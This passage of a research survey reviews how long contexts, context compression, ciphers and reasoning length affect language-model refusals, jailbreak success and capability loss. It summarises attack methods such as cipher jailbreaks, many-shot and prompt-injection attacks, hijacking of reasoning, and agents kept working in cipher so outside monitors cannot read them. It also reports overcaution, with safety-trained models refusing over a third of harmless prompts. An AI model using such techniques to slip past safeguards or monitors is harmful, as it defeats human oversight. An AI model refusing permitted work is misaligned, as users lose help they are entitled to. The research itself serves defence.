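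The timing of an agent's refusal also matters, because an agent that refuses late may already have gathered information or carried out part of a harmful action. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had used at least one tool, and that this share grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

The experiment covered only four models, and the services the researchers used to access them may have applied their own filters. Random tokens also don't look much like the code and tool output that fill a real agent's context. With other kinds of padding, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction and lowest when it was descriptions of other tasks, so a result for one kind of text may not hold for another.

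### Length or training?

Long contexts may weaken refusal by spreading the model's attention over more text, so the request has less influence on the answer. Alternatively, developers may have used mostly short prompts in safety training, and refusal may not carry over fully to long ones. That would be a case of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

The two explanations predict different results from safety training on longer prompts. If short training prompts are the cause, adding long ones should restore refusal at the lengths they cover, and perhaps at somewhat longer ones. If length itself is the cause, the added training should help less, and refusal should still fall as prompts get longer.

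*LongSafety* (2024), a separate project from the benchmark of the same name, tested this kind of training. Safety training on long contexts made models considerably safer there without lowering their scores on general tasks. The improvement partly carried over to other tasks and lengths. This supports the training explanation, but because the carry-over was only partial, it is unclear how much protection would remain at a million tokens.

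A comparison by Kim and colleagues also points to training. Before Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, harmful examples in a long prompt made it more likely to answer a harmful request, while harmless examples did not. The trained version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Both versions have the same architecture, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Length also cannot easily explain why GPT-4.1-nano refused more often in long contexts while Grok 4 Fast refused less often.

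Training on longer prompts may still not be enough. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) kept the prompt length and harmful aim the same but varied how much a model had to infer to recognise the aim. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model refused every request that stated its aim directly, but were less reliable when they had to infer it. In a separate test, they also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model. Developers would therefore have to train models on requests whose harmful aim must be inferred, and check that the models don't start refusing ordinary work.

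Length has a clearer effect on the classifiers that screen text for harm. In *LongGuard* (2026), the share of unsafe content that classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as texts grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. Their accuracy on safe content fell by only 1.3 points.

The researchers then separated the effect of length from that of dilution, which is the fall in the proportion of harmful text as harmless text is added. When they lengthened texts with harmless material, the percentage caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they repeated the harmful material instead, it fell by only about 18 points. Dilution therefore caused most of the drop, but length also had some effect. The same may not be true of a model's own refusals, which depend on different training.

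### Agents

An agent's context grows even without an attacker, because each file it reads and each tool it uses adds text. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused in long-running tasks across millions of tokens, which is more than its context window holds at once. An agent that exceeds its window has to shorten its history or store parts of it elsewhere.

Shortening an agent's context can remove a safeguard. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, points out that a method designed to keep information relevant to the task won't necessarily keep a safety rule that doesn't come up until the agent breaks it. If a user tells an agent at the start never to delete customer records, a summary written hours later may omit that instruction.

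Compression can also weaken refusals that developers trained into the model. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested methods in which a separate encoder turns a prompt into a shorter internal form. One Mistral model's refusal rate on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 42.9% to 31.5%. The models tested refused almost no safe prompts with or without compression, so testing only harmless tasks would not have revealed the problem. Many agents instead compress their history by writing summaries, and the size of the effect may differ for them.

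OpenAI has introduced an alternative to repeatedly compressing a model's context into one summary. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier context windows. OpenAI presents this as a way to preserve requirements and test results. It could also preserve a safety rule, if the agent records the rule or searches for it before acting.

Monitoring an agent from outside has a similar problem. Safety checks usually cover only the current turn or a short stretch of recent text, according to *TRACE* (2026), while signs of harm in a long task may be rare and far apart. Checking short pieces limits the dilution that *LongGuard* measured, but it can miss a series of individually harmless steps that together cause harm.

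## Decoding disguised requests and keeping ability under a jailbreak

An attacker can bury a harmful request in a long text or write it in a cipher, which replaces letters or words with other symbols. Researchers also use ciphers for harmless purposes, because reading an unfamiliar one is a good test of how flexibly a model learns.

A model that cannot decode a disguised request cannot help with it, and that inability keeps it safe. A more capable model loses this protection even if its safeguards are just as good. But decoding takes effort, and a model that struggles to read a request may also answer it badly.

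### Ciphers as a test of learning

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used ciphers to separate the two. They gave models worked examples of ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a product review was positive, and swapped some of the words for unrelated ones. In one version, each swapped word always had the same replacement, so a model could in principle work out the rule. In the other, the replacement changed at random each time, so there was no rule to find. Both versions replaced the same words, so any difference in accuracy should come from learning the rule.

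With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the consistent cipher and 64.7% under the random one. With 50 examples, the gap grew from 7.6 to 10.1 percentage points. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy was higher under the consistent cipher in 13 of 16 combinations, usually by a few points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was more accurate than the 8B model under both ciphers, but the gap between the ciphers was no larger. The gap was also about the same in Meta's instruction-tuned version of the 8B model, so instruction tuning had not removed the ability.

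*Rashid* (2026) tests whether models can learn a language from materials in the prompt. To imitate languages that a model has never seen, it puts ordinary languages into cipher and gives them invented names. The test is valid only if a model cannot undo the cipher and translate from the original language. The models tested could not do this, even with step-by-step instructions. If a future model can, the test will not be valid for that model, and an attacker could use the same skill.

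*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on harmless text and concluded that they could decode only ciphers common in training data. They also failed to decode one simple cipher, partly because it made the text almost eight times as long in tokens. But *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that a model may get the gist of a text without decoding all of it, so a low decoding score is weak evidence that a model cannot understand a disguised request.

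### Early cipher attacks

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) sent harmful requests in several ciphers to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They first checked whether the models could use each cipher by having people judge whether 50 responses were natural and relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from three of the English ciphers only because it couldn't use them. None of its responses with those ciphers were usable, compared with 24%, 86% and 94% of GPT-4's.

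Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo could use a fourth cipher. In that cipher, GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 68.3% of requests about crime, compared with 37.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models are generally less safe when people talk to them in cipher.

Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses in that cipher were usable only 48% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-4. If all the unsafe responses were usable, about 78% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's usable responses were unsafe. Fifty responses are too few to show which model was more willing to help, but the difference in ability is large enough to explain the whole difference in safety. With one Chinese cipher that both models could use, GPT-4 gave unsafe responses 10.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

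Parts of the prompt other than the cipher must also have contributed to the attack's success. When the researchers used a similar prompt without any real cipher, GPT-4 still gave unsafe responses to 70.9% of the English requests.

In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired a harmless decoding benchmark with an attack. On the benchmark, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded 45% of sentences in widely used ciphers, 25% in rare ones and 16% in newly invented ones. Their success fell by an average of 23% when random characters replaced the ordinary sentences, which suggests that the models were partly guessing from common patterns in English sentences.

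GPT-4o decoded all 50 harmful requests written in one well-known cipher but gave unsafe responses to only 10% of them. With an invented cipher, it decoded 98% of the requests and gave unsafe responses to 40%. Decoding skill alone cannot explain the difference, since the model could read both ciphers. Handa and colleagues think developers had already added well-known ciphers to safety training.

In their comparison of models, greater capability had opposite effects on safety. GPT-4o was safer than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is probably smaller, when both could reliably decode the requests, but less safe when only GPT-4o could. Gemini decoded the same invented cipher almost as reliably as GPT-4o but gave unsafe responses to 66% of the requests. When the researchers combined two ciphers, GPT-4o still decoded 92% of requests, and its rate of unsafe responses rose to 78%. Gemini decoded 2% and gave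 unsafe responses to 24%, perhaps because it partly understood some requests.

Ciphers no longer stand out among known attacks. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tried 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open models. The most effective were role play, prompt injection (planting instructions in the text a model reads) and automated searches for text that triggers compliance. The models' training and reasoning ability affected their safety more than their size did.

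### Why ciphers weaken refusal

One explanation for these attacks is mismatched generalization, meaning that the model learned to read more ciphers than its safety training covered. Huang, Li and Tang (2024) propose another in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, which they call computational overload. When a model has to decode a request, write an answer and judge whether the request is harmful, decoding may take up so much of its capacity that it judges the harm badly.

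Researchers taught models new ciphers in the prompt and varied the difficulty. They measured the attack success rate and the models' accuracy on MMLU, a harmless test of general knowledge, under the same ciphers. Accuracy fell steadily as the ciphers became harder, while attack success rose and then fell. Models tended to refuse requests in easy ciphers and to write nonsense in very hard ones. The attack worked best at moderate difficulty, where a model could still read the request but often failed to refuse it.

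In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the more capable models had higher peaks and kept more accuracy at those peaks. Gemini models had no peak, and attacks on them kept improving as the ciphers became easier. All these curves come from only 35 harmful requests, each attempted six times. By the formula for repeated attempts, a 20% success rate per attempt would appear as 74%, so the peaks overstate how often a single attempt works.

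If overload is the cause, stronger models should refuse more often, because a model that reads a cipher easily should have capacity left to judge the request. If the cause is a gap in safety training, reading the cipher more easily won't help until developers close the gap. The results from GPT-4o fit both explanations. It was more cautious than Gemini with a cipher that both could read, and more cautious with a well-known cipher than with an invented one.

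Huang and colleagues also tested Wei and colleagues' proposal that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. Without a classifier, their attack succeeded on 73.8% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A classifier based on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly all of these, but it also blocked 96% of harmless requests. One based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked no harmless requests but lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 percentage points. Both classifiers were general models following written instructions, and classifiers trained for the task might do better. Still, a classifier with the same general ability as the model it protects can miss most of the disguised requests.

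### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model's answer is wrong. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for an attack that translated requests to GPT-4 into a rare language, but they got mostly vacuous or incoherent responses. They also compared automatic judges with human ones and found that a judge that only checks for a refusal overrated attacks by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

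To separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusal should not matter. They sent disguised harmful requests to a model without safety training, and disguised harmless MMLU questions to GPT-4o. In both settings, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to lower answer quality.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of ability its name and defined it as:

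jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answers. The share it answers is a separate figure, the jailbreak's success rate. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, so a tax of 91% means it solved only about 8% of the problems it answered under the jailbreak.

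An attacker can see a refusal and try again, but may not notice a wrong answer, especially without the expertise to check it. A high jailbreak tax can therefore give some protection even when an attack nearly always gets a response.

Because harmful answers are hard to grade, Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions and then tried to jailbreak them. They used instructions or fine-tuning to make Llama models refuse questions about biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's own safeguards. To check that rewording had not made the problems harder, they kept only those the model could solve when reworded to mention harmless subjects such as unicorns.

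The tax varied widely among the eight attacks tested. Attacks in which another model rewrites the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. Many-shot jailbreaking barely reduced accuracy, although in one test it got answers to fewer than 20% of biosecurity questions. Two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got answers more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy under jailbreaks fell by as much as 26%. Overall, an attack's success rate did not predict its tax.

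The most capable models did not keep more of their ability under a jailbreak. The loss was similar for Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and it was no larger on harder mathematics problems. If this held for all attacks, developers could expect some jailbreaks to make answers worse even as models became more capable.

### Smaller losses in stronger Claude models

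Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using newer models and mostly different attacks. They tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Many of the jailbreaks came from people whom Anthropic pays to find weaknesses or from expert testers at government institutes, and the rest from published research.

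The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks:

- GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.
- WMDP Bio tests knowledge related to biological weapons.
- VCT covers practical virology, here without the questions that need images.
- ProtocolQA asks about laboratory procedures.
- CloningScenarios asks about multi-step work with DNA.

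They tried ten wordings for each set of questions and kept the best result, both with and without a jailbreak. An attacker would also look for the wording that gets the best answers, so testing only one could make the loss of ability under a jailbreak look larger than it is.

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The table gives the percentage lost on each benchmark, calculated from the reported accuracies.

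| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP Bio | VCT | ProtocolQA | CloningScenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 30.2 | 31.1 | 33.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 26.8 | 13.7 | 33.8 | 17.6 | 29.7 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.7 | 10.0 | 20.7 | 11.3 | 27.4 | 18.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 17.8 | 6.9 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 17.3 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 4.4 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 7.7 |

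Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 made little difference until Opus 4.6 used maximum reasoning, which lowered its loss on four benchmarks but raised it on CloningScenarios. Without CloningScenarios, its average loss at maximum reasoning would be about 3.5%. CloningScenarios is also the noisiest of the five benchmarks. It appears from its scores to have only about 33 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points.

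The exception shows why the tax alone is a poor measure of danger. With maximum reasoning, Opus 4.6's accuracy on CloningScenarios rose from 75.8% to 97.0% normally and from 62.7% to 73.2% under jailbreaks. The tax grew even though the jailbroken model became more useful. On all five benchmarks, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning scored higher on average than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

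Multiple-choice questions can hide some of the loss because a model can guess correctly without understanding the question. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. Counting only accuracy above that level raises Haiku 4.5's loss on the benchmark from 39.5% to about 64%, and that of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning from 5.5% to about 8%. The stronger model still loses far less, but a weak model might lose more on open-ended questions than the table suggests.

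Zhu and colleagues also calculated the loss differently from Nikolić and colleagues. They scored every question, so a refusal would count as a wrong answer. If Haiku 4.5 refused more of the jailbroken questions than the Opus models did, some of its apparent loss of ability came from refusals.

### Where the ability goes

Stronger models lose less ability under a jailbreak partly because they are better at decoding. Zhu and colleagues examined how Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 responded to GPQA Diamond questions and found that successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A few ciphers still hurt every model's performance.

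Jailbreaks without ciphers followed a different pattern. The loss of ability they caused fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed low, as one would expect if a model needs only enough skill to ignore the irrelevant parts of a prompt.

The amount of text a jailbreak added also predicted how much accuracy was lost. The rank correlation between added tokens and lost accuracy was 0.69, and the pattern held separately for ciphers and for other jailbreaks. How unusual the text looked to a model did not help predict the loss. On CloningScenarios, the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens, so part of the loss may simply come from the difficulty of working with long prompts.

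Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that needed more reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning a benchmark needs, the researchers compared models' normal accuracy when they answered at once and when they could reason first. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

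The pattern was clearest in the stronger models. Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on almost every benchmark, probably because it often failed to decode the question and so never reasoned about it. Zhu and colleagues treat the link with reasoning as suggestive because they used only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. They propose that a complicated jailbreak uses capacity the model needs for the task, and that small errors then build up over many steps, but they did not test this explanation.

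The choice of attacks may explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from greater capability. None of their eight attacks used a cipher, and the ones that reduced performance most had another model rewrite the prompt around the question. A cipher preserves the whole question, so a model that decodes better can recover it, but better decoding doesn't help when a rewritten prompt leads the model away from the task. The two studies also used different model families, and neither shows how the Llama models would have handled the ciphers.

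The problem is harder for an agent, because it may have to stay in cipher for many steps to avoid detection. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training. The agent could use tools and delegate parts of the work to other agents. When the researchers simply gave it a task in cipher, it decoded the task once and continued in plain text, which an outside monitor could have read. They therefore adapted the jailbreaks to keep it working in cipher.

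Across nine jailbreaks, the agent lost an average of 40% of its normal score of 58.6%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model had lost 8% to 15% on the single-question benchmarks. Earlier work by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which Zhu and colleagues cite, may help explain the difference. It found that models reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in a cipher, even if they could translate the cipher accurately.

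The 40% figure could be too high or too low. The agent kept to the cipher in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the jailbreak, and complete concealment might have reduced its ability more. But a more skilled attacker might have adapted the jailbreaks better and preserved more ability.

### A useful answer still has to get past the safeguards

The 7.7% loss measures how much worse models answered harmless questions in a jailbroken form, not how often the jailbreaks work. Zhu and colleagues tested that separately by checking whether harmful exchanges got past Anthropic's classifiers. Most of the 28 jailbreaks did not defeat the current classifiers. At least one complicated cipher got past them more than half the time, but models lost about a third of their ability when using it. One automated attack, however, got past the deployed classifiers with almost no loss of ability.

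An average over all 28 jailbreaks therefore mixes attacks that matter now with many that the classifiers already stop. For a real misuse attempt, the relevant measure is the loss of ability on the attacker's task under the attacks that get through. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks making answers much worse.

Harmless questions are also an imperfect substitute for harmful ones. A model might answer a harmful request without refusing but leave out important details, and the benchmarks would not detect this. Choosing among listed answers is easier than writing a complete procedure, and in some versions of the test the options appeared in plain text after the disguised question, which could have helped a model that had decoded only part of it.

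All the models in the study came from Anthropic. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other companies' models, but the Llama results show that it does not hold for every combination of model and attack. The more capable Claude models may also have been trained differently, which could have improved their decoding independently of their general ability. The case for a shrinking tax is strongest for ciphers and short scientific questions, and weakest for long tasks that an agent has to carry out in disguised form.

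## Reasoning at length

Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept the most ability under a jailbreak when it reasoned at maximum length. Their measurement assumes that the model is already answering, but more reasoning could also change whether it answers. A model that reasons for longer may recognise that a request is harmful, or it may find a justification for granting it, and studies disagree about which effect is stronger.

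The capability test and the safety test use the same procedure, in which researchers raise a model's reasoning effort step by step. The capability test measures the model's accuracy on hard problems, and the safety test measures how often attacks succeed.

### Reasoning effort against attacker effort

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They measured the attack success rate at each combination of reasoning effort and attacker resources. Depending on the attack, those resources were the length of the prompt, the number of attempts, or the number of instructions planted in a web page. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks, and they raised reasoning effort in the same way as for ordinary problems.

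Many of the tests used arithmetic so that it would be clear whether an attack had worked. The model had to add or multiply two numbers, or solve a harder problem from a mathematics benchmark. The prompt also contained a passage controlled by the attacker and an instruction to ignore that passage. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42 to every question, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7.

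In the many-shot version, the attacker's passage contained many examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer passages worked better, in line with the power law for many-shot attacks. But at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in a web page.

The decline was sometimes uneven. When the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by 7, the attack failed against models that reasoned very little, worked better with somewhat more reasoning, and failed again with more still. Zaremba and colleagues think a model needs a minimum of reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern. Weak models were safe from ciphers for a similar reason. A developer who tested only the lowest effort settings could wrongly conclude that reasoning makes the model easier to attack.

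### When the rule is unclear

The results differed when the researchers used requests for harmful help. Plain many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. Rewording the same requests in a known way raised the rate to up to 25%, and more reasoning did not clearly lower it. An automated attacker that revised its approach after each failure succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort.

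Zaremba and colleagues read some of the responses and concluded that many of these successes did not violate OpenAI's policies. The automated attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, and the policies allowed an informative answer to the altered version. The judge compared that answer with the original request and counted it as harmful help. On this account, more reasoning could not lower the success rate because the model was already following the policies.

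The researchers reached this explanation after seeing the results, and they were interpreting their own company's policies. But another of their tests supports it. They selected 60 requests that did violate OpenAI's policies and combined each with 35 published jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the safety scores of the worst tenth of the responses. This average improved almost steadily as the models reasoned more, so reasoning can protect against harmful requests when the policy clearly covers them.

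They also had forty people try to get o1-preview to break its content policies at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers collected 20 successful attacks at each level and then tried each one on the other four levels, which gave 80 trials per level.

| Reasoning effort | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
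| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that also worked (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the results for the middle three levels are too close to tell apart. The benefit of reasoning may be smaller than the bottom row suggests, because the lowest level was tested with attacks that had already succeeded against a model that reasoned more, while the highest was tested with attacks that had only succeeded against a model that reasoned less.

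Zaremba and colleagues describe four conditions for a model to follow a safety rule under attack: the model must separate instructions from other text, a rule must exist, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to cases unlike those in its training. They present their results as evidence about only the last condition. If nobody has decided whether a request is acceptable, a longer chain of thought cannot settle the question.

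### Too little reasoning, or too much

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker may try to reduce it. Zaremba and colleagues found that they could make o1-mini reason less, and that other attacks then succeeded more often. This worked less well on o1-preview. Developers can watch for this attack, since unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length. The researchers suspect that the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. But a confusing attack might lengthen the reasoning and succeed for separate reasons, so the pattern doesn't prove that longer reasoning made the attacks succeed. It still means that developers cannot treat a long chain of thought as evidence that the model considered the request carefully.

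Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found that long reasoning about unrelated matters can weaken a model's refusal.

Part of the problem may be that models often fail to recover from a bad line of reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave open models pieces of reasoning unrelated to the question. Most models correctly identified the reasoning as irrelevant when asked, and larger models did better. But when the researchers inserted the same text into a model's own chain of thought, the model tended to continue it and its accuracy dropped sharply.

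Larger models recovered less well than smaller ones from short irrelevant passages inserted into their reasoning. In a jailbreak version of the test, the smallest model in each of three families gave the fewest harmful answers. But when the attack was in the user's message instead, larger models gave fewer harmful answers in the one family for which Yang and colleagues report that comparison. A model's resistance to attacks on its prompt therefore may not predict its resistance to attacks on its reasoning. Attacks on reasoning matter for agents that search the web or run code while they reason, because outside text can enter their chain of thought.

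### Open models with fixed budgets

OpenAI did not publish details of how it increased the o1 models' reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning length they could set directly. They used budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. A model that reached its budget had to answer at once, and a model that finished early had to continue reasoning.

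They used three kinds of attack. The first was prompt injection, with instructions planted in a document. The second was prompt extraction, in which the attacker tries to get the model to reveal a secret in its instructions. The third was a set of plain harmful requests in 45 categories.

The researchers scored each attack in two ways. They first looked only at the final answer, which is all that users see when a company hides the reasoning. They then looked only at the reasoning and checked whether it contained the harmful or secret material. The table shows how resistance, the share of attacks that failed, changed as the budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

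| Attack | Final answer only | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to about 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to under 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to about 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed at about 70% | Models fell by 20% to 40% |

The results for final answers match the pattern in the o1 models. Wu and colleagues had given the models a clear rule not to follow instructions in the document, and the models with more time applied it more often. The models had no such rule for the harmful requests, which the researchers suggest were too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help.

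### When an attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide their models' reasoning from users. Anyone running an open model can read all of its reasoning, and Wu and colleagues name xAI's Grok as a commercial service that also showed its reasoning in 2025. They explain the decline in the last column with a short calculation.

Suppose that each new token has a probability p of being harmful, for example because it reveals a secret. The token is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all of the first L tokens are harmless with probability (1 − p)^L. The chance that at least one is harmful is therefore:

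P = 1 − (1 − p)^L

The formula is the same as for repeated attack attempts, with tokens in place of attempts. If p is 0.0001, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens of reasoning and about 80% for 16,000.

The tokens don't have to be independent, and the risk can vary from one token to the next. The formula gives a lower bound on P as long as the risk never falls below p, whatever the model has already written. But a model that is writing a polite refusal may have almost no chance of producing anything harmful.

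For example, if the risk starts at 0.0001 per token and halves every 1,000 tokens, the total chance of a harmful token levels off at about 13%, however long the model reasons. Whether a long chain of thought is dangerous depends on how quickly the risk declines, and a developer cannot learn that rate from the formula.

A weaker claim holds without any assumption about p. The chance of finding a harmful token can only rise or stay the same as the text grows, because further reasoning cannot remove one that the model has already written. The scoring method therefore made some decline in the last column almost inevitable. The experiments add a measure of its size, which was very large for prompt injection and much smaller for harmful requests.

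A harmful token in the reasoning also doesn't always cause harm, as Wu and colleagues point out:

- In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the model's answer or action. If the reasoning repeats the planted instruction but the answer ignores it, the attack has failed.
- In prompt extraction, a secret is out as soon as the attacker can read it, even if the final answer withholds it.
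- With harmful requests, the reasoning may contain usable instructions that the final answer leaves out. A single token is rarely enough here, so the formula fits this case less well than the leak of a password.

The steepest decline in the table, for prompt injection, is therefore the one that matters least in practice.

Hiding the reasoning removes much of this risk, but a model that can use tools while it reasons may still take a harmful action before it reaches its final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside services from within their reasoning. One Phi-4 model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no real tools, so this is only early evidence.

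Attackers can also extract a model's hidden reasoning. The researchers cite a public competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs. Each model did so at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

Longer reasoning can improve a model's decision about whether to refuse only if the model makes that decision while it reasons. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the outcome is often predictable before the reasoning starts. They studied four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

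They recorded each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from it whether the model would eventually refuse. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen request that the model refused than to one that it answered. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A probe given only the first word did little better than guessing.

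Many requests are obviously harmful or obviously harmless, and a probe could predict the outcome by recognising which is which, even if the model hasn't yet settled on a response. Ri and colleagues therefore also checked whether later reasoning changed the outcome. They cut chains of thought short at various points and generated eight final responses from each point. They scored the disagreement among the responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the responses agree. The average was below 0.2 once a model had written the first 20% of its reasoning. A 95% to 5% split gives 0.19, so by that point the outcome was usually close to settled.

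In 15% to 34% of chains of thought, the model switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Most of these switches, 71% to 92% depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the final response. Someone reading such a passage may think the model is weighing the request when its answer is already nearly certain.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, attribute a larger role in refusal to the reasoning. They had four open models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then generated five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains, so which chain a model happened to write affected whether it refused.

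They then examined 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended heavily on the chain. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output), the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same sentences had similar effects on another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which may have learned the same associations. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually as the model reasoned.

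The two papers are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, and for most of them the model's response was predictable from the start. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests to which the model's response varied. Even then, the distilled model usually settled the outcome well within the first fifth of its reasoning. Ri and colleagues also found that most of the uncertainty disappeared in that first fifth.

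Early decisions could also explain why the open models with fixed budgets refused harmful requests at about the same rate at every budget. The smallest budget was 100 tokens, enough for several sentences. If a model usually decides whether to refuse within those sentences, raising the budget to 16,000 tokens would change little.

The way a model's response begins seems to strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. When Li and colleagues controlled the opening in attacks on 32 open models, the average success rate rose to 3.34 times its previous level. For one model, it rose from 0.6% to 96.3%.

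### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

A model that refuses everything is safe from every jailbreak, so a fall in attack success may show only that the model has become more cautious. Ri and colleagues therefore measured both kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most written as jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless ones from collections designed to provoke needless refusals. Because these requests were chosen to be difficult, error rates on ordinary requests would be much lower than those in the table.

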